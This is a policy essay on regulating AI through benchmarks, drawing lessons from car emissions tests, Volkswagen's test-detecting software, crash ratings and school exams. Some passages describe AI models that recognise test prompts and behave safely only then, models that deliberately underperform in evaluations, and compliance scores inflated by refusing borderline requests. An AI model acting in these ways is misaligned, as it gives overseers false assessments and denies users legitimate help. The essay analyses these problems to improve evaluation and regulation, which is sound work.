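*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) compared Chinese and foreign models on 2,303 questions. The Chinese models' advantage was largest on questions about the constitution and socialist values and smaller on commercial ones. Models with high compliance scores got them by refusing ambiguous or borderline requests, which is an easy way to avoid harmful answers. The official limit on refusing legitimate questions is meant to discourage this, but each company chooses those questions itself.

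Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community political requests that differed only in the country concerned. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They also refused some mild political criticism, even though they could tell criticism apart from attempts to organise people. The models that refused most were not the hardest to get around by rewording the request, so a regulator that looked only at refusal rates would have overrated them.

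One would expect this if developers were aiming at refusal rates, but it doesn't prove that the rules caused it. Liu and colleagues point out that Chinese and American models also differ in training data, design and safety training, so comparing them cannot identify the effect of regulation.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of citing an AI test in law. To measure it, researchers would need scores from the same developers on a cited test and a similar uncited one, before and after the citation. China's current system is a poor source of such data because every company uses different questions. The case that legal citation makes gaming worse therefore rests on incentives, on what developers already do for commercial reasons, and on experience in other industries.

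### When training to the test makes a model safer

A defender of named tests can reply that the public should want companies to train their models to a good test. If the test's questions resemble what fraudsters really ask, a model that learns to refuse them will also refuse many real fraudsters. That makes customers safer even if the company trained the model only to pass.

The cost model can include this. Suppose that training on questions like those in the test still costs 1 unit per point, but half of each point is now a real improvement. The company spends 8 units to get from 82 to 90, and true safety rises to 86. Each real point costs 2 units, compared with 5 through general work. Training to the test is the cheaper way to make the model safer as long as more than a fifth of each point is real. The score of 90 still overstates the model's safety by four points, so the authority should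 not treat it as a measurement. But the rule has done some good, particularly if the company would otherwise have done nothing.

The reply is strongest when the test covers the full range of requests the model will meet in use, and when behaving safely is the easiest way to score well. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Eriksson and colleagues describe an AI system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately, but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20 per cent. Nobody had tried to cheat. The system had picked up the shortcut in training, and its answers received full credit on the test.

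Careful design can close some of these shortcuts. Wang and colleagues repaired four of the agent benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws, and cut the share of tasks that could be exploited from nearly all to under 10 per cent. Such repairs make it harder to cheat the scoring, but a developer could still train on the questions.

A drafter can't tell from the official score whether half of a gain reflects real improvement or only a tenth. A company whose model rises from 82 to 90 gets the same certificate either way. The authority can judge this better by testing the model on questions the developer has never seen, if the rule allows this.

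## What happened when other regulators fixed a test

Carmakers and schools faced fixed official tests long before AI developers did, and researchers have compared some of the results with independent data. These comparisons are the best available guide to how much of a gain on an official test is real.

A chatbot's score on FraudPrompt-400 could rise for three reasons. The chatbot may have become better at recognising fraud in general. It may have become better at recognising only the kinds of fraud in the 400 prompts. Or the developer may have set out to deceive by building it to behave well only when it recognises the test.

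### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

For about two decades, the EU took a car's official fuel consumption from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver put the car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a chassis dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars. Testers calculated carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions and fuel use from the captured exhaust. Carmakers paid the outside companies that ran the tests.

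At first the fuel figure mattered mainly for labels and advertising. In 2007 the EU announced limits on the average CO2 emissions of each maker's new cars, and in 2009 it made them law. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, report that no carmaker met the limits when the EU announced them. Makers that changed nothing would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also began to tax cars based on their official emissions. The EU kept the existing test when it attached heavy consequences to it, so researchers can compare the years before and after.

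The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has published a series of these comparisons. The 2018 edition, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), uses fuel data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries from 15 sources, including fuel cards, drivers' own logs and magazine tests. Emissions on the road were 8 per cent above the official figure for cars from 2001 and 39 per cent above it for cars from 2017. Drivers vary widely, and those who log their fuel may not be typical, but the gap widened in all 15 sources.

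Reynaert and Sallee found a similar result in a Dutch fuel-card company's records, which covered more than 250,000 drivers and 66 million visits to fuel stations. The gap was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, then rose steeply to more than 50 per cent for 2014 models. They estimate that about 65 per cent of the apparent gains in fuel economy since the policy began were false. Their gap is larger than the ICCT's, probably in part because most of these drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel.

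Some of the gap has innocent causes. Air conditioning and entertainment systems use energy on the road, but testers leave them off in the laboratory. Tietge and colleagues cite studies that attribute most of the increase to optimisation for the test and loopholes in the procedure. One estimate attributes more than half of the gap to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory. The rules did not expressly forbid modifying the test car, and according to media and industry accounts, makers taped over its seams, removed the side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. The gap also tended to jump when a maker released a new version of a model, as one would expect if engineers were designing for the test.

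These tricks fall somewhere between deception and improvement confined to the test. Carmakers broke no explicit rule, but they taped the seams of the cars they tested and not of the cars they sold.

Cars did become cleaner, however. The yearly averages in the ICCT report, with road emissions estimated from German drivers' logs, allow a rough calculation of how much:

| Period | Fall in official emissions | Estimated fall on the road |
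|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2007, before the limits | 11 g/km | 2 g/km |
| 2007 to 2017, after the EU announced them | 40 g/km | 17 g/km |

After 2007, a little over two-fifths of the official gain also appeared on the road, so the official figures were more than double the real progress. But emissions on the road had hardly moved in the six years before the limits, and they fell about five times as fast in the ten years after. National taxes changed in the same period, so the limits may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the improvement was real, and the false part of the official gain doesn't make the policy a failure.

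Tietge and colleagues estimated that an average car buyer paid about €400 a year in unexpected fuel costs. But Reynaert and Sallee simulated the whole market and found that gaming left buyers better off overall, even when it fooled them, because carmakers saved money on compliance and passed some of the saving on in lower prices. The harm fell on the environment instead. A chatbot's customers might likewise prefer a cheap model that games a safety test to an expensive one that doesn't, because the resulting harm, such as phishing emails, would fall on other people.

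### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Some of the company's diesel cars contained software that recognised a test and turned the full emissions controls on only while it lasted. In normal driving, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

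The software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". This was possible because the procedure was fixed and published, so the engineers knew what to program the software to detect. Repeating the test would not have exposed the software, because it would have detected the test again.

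Volkswagen's excess emissions, at 40 times the limit, were far larger than the 39 per cent fuel gap, although the two figures concern different pollutants. But only one group of companies had the Volkswagen software in its cars, while Reynaert and Sallee found similar patterns in the fuel gap for all carmakers. So an authority that looked only for cheating would have missed most of the fuel problem.

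An AI model could also learn to tell a test from ordinary use. Benchmark prompts are often short and tidy, without the typing errors and irrelevant detail that real users include. A developer could deliberately train a model to be careful whenever it gets such a prompt, but the model could also learn this by accident if its safety training consisted mostly of prompts like these. The authority would then have a misleading score even though nobody meant to deceive it, and a rule that punishes only deliberate deception would not apply.

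### A new cycle and a meter in every car

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the old cycle with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure, a laboratory test designed to be closer to real driving. It also introduced tests on public roads for nitrogen oxides, but not for CO2. Since 2021 it has required new cars with a combustion engine to carry a meter that records how much fuel they use and how far they travel, and the European Commission compares the results with the official fuel-use figures.

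In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) analysed meter readings from about 8 million cars, along with fuel logs from German drivers.

| Cars | Official test | Source of road data | Road emissions above official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered in 2018, without plug-in hybrids | Old cycle | Drivers' logs | 30% |
| Registered in 2018, without plug-in hybrids | New cycle | Drivers' logs | About 8% |
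| Registered in 2023, without plug-in hybrids | New cycle | Drivers' logs | 12% |
| Registered in 2023, without plug-in hybrids | New cycle | Fuel meters | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 | New cycle | Fuel meters | 401% |

The new cycle removed most of the gap for ordinary cars, but both the meters and the logs show that the gap grew by about 1.5 percentage points between 2021 and 2023. The meters show a larger gap than the logs, probably because the logs come mainly from private owners while the meters also cover company cars.

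The result for plug-in hybrids has a different cause. These cars can run on a battery or an engine, so the official figure depends on an assumption about how much of the distance they cover on battery power. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 g/km on its engine. If the regulator assumes that owners drive 80 per cent of the distance on the battery, the official figure is 30 g/km. If owners often don't charge the car and drive only 30 per cent of the distance on the battery, the true figure is 105 g/km. The error is in the scoring rule, so it occurs even if the laboratory measured both modes perfectly, and makers can benefit from it without altering the test car.

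This assumption probably helps to explain why on-road emissions from new cars with combustion engines have barely fallen under the new cycle. Between 2018 and 2023, their official emissions fell by 16 per cent, but their emissions on the road fell by only 1 per cent. Across all new cars, on-road emissions fell by 15 per cent, and Díaz and colleagues attribute this larger fall to the growing share of fully electric cars.

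The European Environment Agency (2026) published the latest meter data in September, covering cars registered up to 2024. According to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment, plug-in hybrids from 2024 emitted 145 g/km on the road, against an official figure of 24 g/km. The EU adjusted its assumption about battery use in 2025 and plans to do so again in 2027. The carmakers' industry group, ACEA, has been lobbying to cancel the second adjustment.

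Even so, makers responded to the first adjustment by improving their cars. Transport & Environment's *Still smoking* found that in upgraded models, longer battery range offset three-quarters of the rise in official emissions from the adjustment. A longer range is a real change to the car, but it cuts emissions only if the owner plugs the car in.

Changing the test also gave carmakers a new opportunity to game the rules. The EU planned to set its 2025 targets relative to how cars performed on the new cycle around 2020, so a poor early result would make a carmaker's later targets easier to meet. Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* warned that raising the starting figure by 10 g/km would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025. This was a campaign group's forecast, but the incentive is clear. An AI rule that required a 20 per cent improvement on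 a model's first score would give developers the same reason to score poorly at first.

Independent checks may have kept the problem smaller in the United States. Tietge, quoted in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), said that independent testing of cars on the road had been standard practice there for years and that the gap had grown much less than in Europe. American law is also more explicit about the test car and the procedure, as Reynaert and Sallee note, so the road checks may not be the whole explanation. EU authorities now also check cars already in service. They must report any "artificial strategies" they find to the European Commission, which takes them into account when it calculates the maker's average emissions.

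The meter is the hardest part of this repair to copy for AI. Litres of fuel per kilometre mean the same thing in the laboratory and on the road. A developer could count how often its chatbot refuses real users, but somebody would still have to decide which of those users were trying to commit fraud. Without an agreed measure of harm in everyday use, the gap between test results and everyday use could become as large as it did for European cars, and nobody could measure it.

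### Crash tests on the driver's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation funded by insurers, rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Carmakers are not legally bound by its ratings, but they take them seriously. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with only the front corner on the driver's side. Such crashes are dangerous because the impact misses most of the structure meant to absorb it.

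Automotive Fleet reported that 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles between the start of the test and June 2016, and that nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. The ratings do not measure how many lives these changes saved, but a car that keeps its shape around a test dummy in this crash should also protect a human driver in a similar one.

The IIHS then checked whether the passenger was equally safe. It took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. According to Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*, three of the others were acceptable, two were marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 was poor.

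This is the clearest example of improvement confined to what the test covers. Makers had strengthened the side that the IIHS tested, and most had not done the same for the other. Seven models are too few to estimate how common the problem was across all cars. Passengers had missed out on an improvement that drivers received, though the results do not suggest that they had become less safe than before 2012. The difference matters because more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

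Becky Mueller, who led the IIHS study, defended the manufacturers, telling Green Car Reports that in the short term, quick fixes on the driver's side were better than delaying improvements. Her argument holds as long as someone later checks the rest of the car. The IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating in 2017, using an almost identical crash with a second dummy in the passenger seat. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. The two rounds may not have covered the same models, so they are not a strict before-and-after comparison.

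An AI authority could copy the 2016 check with little effort. It could take chatbots that pass FraudPrompt-400 in English and give them the same requests in Polish, or spread each request over ten messages. A large drop in a chatbot's score would suggest that its developer had improved only what the test covers.

Publishing an AI benchmark is much riskier than publishing a crash test. Carmakers knew every detail of the small overlap test, but they still had to build a car that protected the dummy. A developer that knows the 400 prompts can train its model to refuse those prompts and little else.

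### School exams and predictable questions

In the 1990s, Texas used a statewide exam, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, to reward or penalise pupils, teachers and schools. Scores rose rapidly. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) checked the gains against results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test that carried no penalties for schools and so gave teachers little reason to prepare pupils for it.

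They found that Texas fourth-graders, who are about nine or ten years old, had improved significantly more in maths on the national test than pupils in the country as a whole, but less than they had on the state exam. The state's pupils had therefore learned more maths but, as with the European cars, the official results exaggerated the improvement.

In *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, Lorence replied that the state scores were more valid than Klein and colleagues had implied. Using data on all eligible public school pupils, Lorence showed that scores on the state exam had a moderate to high correlation with scores on another test, the Stanford-9. This is good evidence that the exam distinguished stronger pupils from weaker ones, but it does not show whether the gains were real. If coaching raised every pupil's score by ten points, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same, but the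 average would be ten points too high. An AI benchmark can likewise rank models correctly and still overstate how safe they all are. A buyer who only wants the safest of five models could still use such a benchmark, but a regulator with a pass mark could approve models that should fail.

Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, looked for the source of such gains in the questions on three states' maths and reading exams. The exams were given under No Child Left Behind, a federal law that held schools to account for their results. Each exam was supposed to cover a list of standards, meaning things that pupils should know or be able to do. In practice, a few standards predictably carried a large share of the points, while others never appeared. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more of the points in earlier years, which suggests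 that teachers had concentrated on those standards.

Teachers might also spend more time on a standard because it is important, so the pattern does not prove that they did this because of the exam. The extra learning still has value, since a pupil who has practised fractions because they come up every year can do fractions. But pupils miss whatever the teacher left out to make time for them, and the exam can't measure this loss because it has no questions on the omitted material.

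There was also cheating. A Texas grand jury indicted the Austin school district for altering scores to raise its pass rate, and journalists in Dallas reported that some teachers had asked weaker pupils to stay at home on test day. City Journal recounts both stories but cautions that such anecdotes don't show how widespread the behaviour was. An AI company could do something similar to keeping weak pupils at home by testing its most careful model and selling a different one.

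Of the three fields, exams are the closest to AI benchmarks, because both use a limited set of questions to judge a much wider range of ability. Like a teacher, a developer can see which subjects carry the points, and has little reason to work on risks that barely affect the Chinese pass mark. But a teacher has limited lessons and can only guess at next year's questions, while a developer with access to the test items can quickly train a model on all of them. The exam studies therefore probably understate how far scores on a fixed, public AI benchmark could drift from real safety.

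### How fast a distortion grows and how fast it can be fixed

The two-fifths figure for European cars can't be applied to AI. The earlier cost example assumed what share of each point was real, and the car data can't replace that assumption because they mix test-specific work with general engineering. The share also depends on how cheaply a company can raise the score without improving the product. Taping over a seam costs almost nothing, while strengthening the front of a car is expensive. Training a model on a few hundred prompts is closer in cost to taping the seam.

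AI developers can also act faster than carmakers. The fuel gap took more than a decade to peak, partly because it grew most when carmakers launched redesigned models. A developer can retrain a chatbot within weeks of seeing a new test, so a regulator who waits ten years for a clear trend will be far too late.

On the other hand, chatbots are also cheaper to check than cars. The IIHS has to destroy a car to learn how it performs in a crash, and the EU needed a meter in every new car to get reliable fuel data. An authority with access to a chatbot can ask it thousands of new questions in an afternoon, but it also needs the power to act on the answers.

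The IIHS was able to change its test much faster than the EU. It published its passenger-side results in June 2016 and had a new rating in place the following year, because it owned the test and could add to it whenever it chose. The ICCT first reported a growing fuel gap in 2012, but the EU did not start replacing the old cycle until 2017, and in 2019 dealers could still register new cars approved under it.

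## Choosing what to require: a result, a process or a test

Before choosing a test, a drafter has to decide what the rule should oblige a company to do. For the chatbot that should not help with fraud, the rule could take one of three forms:

- "The model shall score at least 95 per cent on FraudPrompt-400, version 1.0."
- "The chatbot shall assist with fewer than one in 1,000 of the requests it receives for help with fraud."
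- "The provider shall identify how people could use the chatbot for fraud, test for those uses with sound methods, correct the weaknesses it finds, and give the authority its reasons for releasing the chatbot."

The limit of one in 1,000 is a performance-based requirement, which specifies the result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. The duty to identify, test and correct is a management-based requirement, under which the company must plan, carry out and document its own risk assessment.

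*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares rules that require a result or a process with rules that prescribe a technology, such as a particular pollution filter. Prescribing a technology works best when companies operate in similar ways and their methods change slowly. AI developers work in different ways and change their methods quickly, so a rule that fixed a training method would soon be out of date.

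Coglianese and Lazer would class a pass mark on a product test as a performance standard too, since the company can build the product however it likes. But a drafter has good reason to separate requiring a result from requiring a test score, because a rule can state a result without fixing how anyone measures it.

### The case for naming a test

When a rule names a test, the company has to prove only its score, which the authority can check by rerunning the 400 prompts. The company knows before launch whether its model complies, and a court can settle a dispute without deciding what "safe" means. Every model answers the same prompts, so the authority can compare models and see whether they improve from year to year.

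Looser rules tend to lose some of these advantages. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004), a literature review, suggests that companies may be less sure what will satisfy a performance-based rule and that inspectors may apply it inconsistently. Large companies may also gain an edge because they can better afford to develop their own ways of complying. May treats these effects as hypotheses, since few studies had measured them.

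Evaluation requirements that don't name a test can be hard for small AI companies to meet. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk, and lists a doctorate or three years of relevant work among the qualifications expected of evaluators. A start-up without such evaluators could still run FraudPrompt-400 in an afternoon. The Code lets small companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, but the authority learns less about a model from a less detailed report.

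A named test also stops a company from choosing an easy test or skipping the subject. CSET (2025) cites a report in which fewer than half of the AI companies reviewed described substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism. The authorities would have learned something about the other companies from even a mediocre compulsory test.

### What today's tests leave out

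Naming a test makes sense only if a suitable one exists. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well six prominent benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's code. They excluded tests of pure coding or mathematics, chose five benchmarks that leading developers cite in their public reports, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. The six contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

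The researchers had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with the capabilities and tendencies from the Code that the question tested. To check the labels, experts classified 597 questions by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The researchers then decided which capabilities and tendencies could contribute to each of the Code's four main risks, and counted the questions for each risk.

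| Risk in the EU code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of these weapons |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on hacking |
| Loss of human control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

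The 88 per cent for manipulation is misleading because it consists mostly of ordinary factual questions, which count on the grounds that a wrong answer is a false statement. The figure for loss of control is also too high, since 813 of the 844 questions concern "misalignment" and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer them all correctly and still deceive the people supervising it.

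The expert check was too small to test the rarest labels. With only 17 weapons questions in the whole collection, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the AI model may have missed some. But it would have had to miss a great many to change the overall result. A more important limit is that the study covered general benchmarks and left out specialised tests, including confidential ones that outside evaluators run. It therefore shows that a drafter can't cover the risk of loss of control by citing the benchmarks that developers usually publish, but not that nobody can test for it.

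Tests designed for safety also have weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 test only known risks, typically with prompts fixed in advance. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of risks that researchers already anticipate, and only two are designed to find dangers that nobody had foreseen.

Most of the 210 benchmarks also count all failures equally. In 166 of them, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass. Only 36 grade how serious a failure is, and 14 of those give a principled basis for the grades. FraudPrompt-400 has the same defect, because it deducts one point for a phishing email whether the email is clumsy or convincing. Only 72 benchmarks have documentation that describes their blind spots, so a drafter often can't learn from it what a test leaves out.

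A named test can fail even if nobody games it, because every company can pass while the authority has thousands of comparable scores on minor risks and almost no evidence on the worst ones. Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for a "portfolio of evidence" that adds red teaming and monitoring of systems in use to benchmark scores.

### Requiring a result

Coglianese (2015) notes in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that the Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama administrations all favoured performance-based rules. The reasoning is that a company knows its own product better than any regulator and can find the cheapest way to make it safe. A limit on exhaust emissions, for instance, leaves the carmaker free to change the engine, the weight of the car or the fuel mixture.

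Coglianese objects that such a rule can "only be as good as a regulator's ability to monitor outcomes". To enforce the limit of one in 1,000, someone has to work out which users wanted help with fraud and how many of them got it, and the company holds the records.

The authority will probably respond by publishing guidance on how to measure compliance, with a set of prompts and a scoring method. The rule then has a named test again, but in a document the legislature never debated. Without such guidance, each company will measure compliance in its own way, which makes a breach hard to prove.

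The burden of proof depends on the wording. Under "the chatbot shall assist with fewer than one in 1,000", the authority normally has to prove a breach, often after the harm has happened. Under "the provider shall demonstrate that the chatbot assists with fewer than one in 1,000", the company has to produce the evidence before release.

To be 95 per cent confident that a system's true failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 representative requests with no failures. A perfect score on 400 prompts would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 130. No practical number of trials would be enough for a rare catastrophe.

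A result rule has one advantage over a benchmark score, because it can take account of how people use the product. Suppose two chatbots each fail 5 per cent of fraud prompts, but one receives ten fraud requests per million messages and the other receives 1,000. In every two million messages, the first helps with fraud about once and the second about 100 times. Yu and colleagues estimate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in risk once they are in use. But an authority can only take account of how people use a product if it can see the product's traffic.

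Drafters can also choose too narrow a result. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes American rules that required child-resistant medicine containers. Manufacturers complied, but adults found the containers hard to open and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air bags passed a test that used a dummy the size of an average man, and some killed children and small adults. Regulators later required containers that adults could open and tests with dummies of several sizes. A limit on an AI system's help with fraud would likewise need a limit on its refusals of legitimate requests.

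### New Zealand's leaking buildings

New Zealand adopted performance-based building rules with very little measurement to support them. The Building Act 1991 replaced detailed codes with broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders decide how to meet them. Either the local authority or a private certifier could confirm that a building complied. The Act did not require inspections during construction.

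Builders began to put up houses in a Mediterranean style, with untreated timber frames and a continuous outer skin with no drainage gap behind it. According to *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012), these changes came gradually and for separate reasons, and together they removed the features that had kept older houses dry. Rain got in, and the frames rotted. The first signs appeared in the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national crisis only in 2002.

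The rules gave little detail on keeping out moisture, and the authorities had approved no methods for making buildings weathertight. May describes local officials and poorly trained certifiers trying to judge cladding systems they did not understand. Developers could build where officials were lenient and choose who certified the work, which led to "a race to the bottom in building approval standards".

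Zuccollo and Hensen cite estimates that the problem affected between 22,000 and 89,000 homes and created liabilities of NZ$11.3 billion. Many of the building companies had closed by the time owners sought compensation, so local authorities ended up with most of the cost.

The type of rule was only part of the cause. May points out that similar cladding failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. Officials there reacted sooner, and Vancouver suspended the method until the code was updated. May concludes that New Zealand's old rules would probably not have prevented the leaks but would very likely have exposed them before they became a crisis.

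Whether the reform did more harm than good is also uncertain. Zuccollo and Hensen report a rough calculation by the economist Brent Layton, who put the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values. A productivity gain of 1.8 per cent a year from the freer rules would have offset that cost, but the calculation doesn't show that the industry achieved this gain. In 2004 the government brought in a regime that Mumford (2010), in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, calls "still performance-based but more conservative".

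An AI law that required models to be "safe" and let developers choose their own auditors would repeat much of the 1991 arrangement. Auditors would have no agreed methods for judging new techniques, and developers could look for the most lenient auditor. If the harm took years to appear, the developer might no longer exist to pay for it.

### Requiring a process

Management-based rules are most useful where the authority can't easily measure the result and companies differ too much for one prescribed method. Coglianese and Lazer use American meat safety as an example. Inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Since the late 1990s, each plant has had to work out where contamination could occur, set limits at those points, monitor them, correct failures and keep records.

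*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI needs the same approach because general-purpose models have too many uses, and change too quickly, for uniform performance tests to cover them. It makes an exception for narrow tasks, where a standard test can still work.

The company must then prove that it did a competent job, and the authority must be able to recognise a poor one. "Sound methods" alone would give an official little to go on. The EU's code goes further by requiring evaluations to meet defined criteria:

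- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible in the test itself. Evidence for it can include large samples, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of the training data.
- External validity means that the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. A company can support this by recording how the test differs from real use.
- Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.
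- "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond current best practice.

A company that trained its chatbot on FraudPrompt-400 and then reported the score would fail on internal validity. If it tested only short, tidy messages in English, it would struggle to show external validity for a chatbot with users all over Europe. The criteria exclude many bad uses of a test without specifying which test to use, and they don't go out of date when a new test appears.

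The Code also requires companies to make a serious effort to find dangerous abilities. Evaluators must be as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and must use methods that reduce the risk of the model deliberately underperforming. They must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, which few of the benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues include.

This flexibility gives companies less certainty than a pass mark would. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act.

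### When companies choose their own tests

The obvious objection is that a company will choose tests its model passes. It also decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees some protection in the duty to define risk levels in advance, because a company can't then quietly adjust its tolerance just before a release. A company can still relax a limit by updating its framework, if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days.

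One of the Code's two main answers to this objection is independent external evaluators, who must have relevant expertise and no financial or managerial dependence on the company. They get adequate time and access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. A company that picked easy tests would therefore risk an outsider running harder ones.

But the company appoints the evaluators, and New Zealand's experience shows the risk of letting the regulated party choose who checks its work. The Code also excuses a company that looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. A public call lasting 20 business days counts as an adequate search, though the company must then allow for the extra uncertainty of having no external evaluation. The Code also exempts models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". A drafter could close much of this gap by having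 the authority choose the evaluators and charge the company for them.

The other answer is to require documentation. Before release, the company must give the AI Office its relevant results, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. A company can still choose a weak test, but it has to defend the choice in writing to an authority that can ask for more samples.

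Written reasons only help if someone qualified reads them. CSET notes that companies need to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, so outside researchers will often be unable to review the reasons for the authority. Many American meat inspectors, for example, lacked the training in microbiology to judge the new plans. May describes a ConAgra beef plant that had repeated problems from January 2001, but inspectors took no action. In summer 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an *E. coli* outbreak.

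A drafter also has to require the company to act on what it learns. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow their plans. The EU's code is stricter, since a company may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, although the company uses its own criteria to decide this.

The external checks and written reasons weaken the objection but don't remove it. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that management-based strategies can produce good results in environmental policy but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main approach.

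The American meat rules suggest a way to combine a process with a test. According to May, government inspectors collected samples and tested them for salmonella against an enforceable standard, which was the main check on whether the plants' own plans worked. For *E. coli*, plants did their own testing and compared the results with official criteria, but exceeding those criteria was not in itself a breach. The rules differed because scientists knew enough about salmonella to set a defensible limit, but not yet enough about *E. coli*. An AI authority could likewise require companies to report scores on promising tests, but set pass marks only for tests backed by good evidence.

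### Relying less on measurement

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, doubt that better tests will solve the problem, because they expect Goodhart's law to undermine every metric. They want rules to specify who takes part in a decision and what counts as evidence of harm, instead of a number to reach. If a social platform promoted divisive posts to keep people scrolling, for example, engineers, independent researchers and affected users would regularly review who was being harmed.

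They recommend keeping measurement but using several measures that constrain one another. A hiring system, for example, would be measured separately on accuracy and on equal selection rates, with no combined score that could hide a weakness. They also want a body whose main job is to check whether the tests still measure what they should.

In most current tests, the model's weights stay fixed, and any adaptation comes later, when the developer trains a new version. Their claim that AI models learn from an evaluation while it is under way, with no human in between, is therefore overstated. The law can still control much of the problem through the developer, for example by forbidding it to train on test questions.

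Their proposal also depends on measurement more than it first appears to. One of their warning signs is a gap between benchmark gains and real-world outcomes, which nobody can see without measuring the outcomes. A company could also hold every review and answer every question while its chatbot kept helping fraudsters. The proposal is more useful as an addition to another rule, where it would require the authority to check its own tests. Gasser and colleagues accept that no existing institution can yet do this work.

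### Matching the requirement to the risk

Coglianese and Lazer base the choice on how easily the authority can measure results and how similar the companies are. The table below keeps their measurement criterion and adds the severity of the harm and the authority's capacity. The table is a starting point for judgement, and no one has tested it on AI rules.

| Can tests measure the risk well? | Harm if a failure goes unnoticed | Authority's technical capacity | What to require |
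|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Moderate | Low | A named test with a pass mark |
| Yes | Moderate | High | A stated result, with the authority choosing how to measure it |
| Yes | Severe | Low or high | A pass mark as a minimum, plus a documented safety process and checks in use |
| No | Moderate | Low | Scores on a named test without a pass mark, plus reports of incidents |
| No | Moderate | High | A documented process that meets quality criteria |
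| No | Severe | High | The same process with external evaluators, and no release before the authority has reviewed the reasons |
| No | Severe | Low | As above, with evaluators whom the authority appoints and outside experts to review the reasons |

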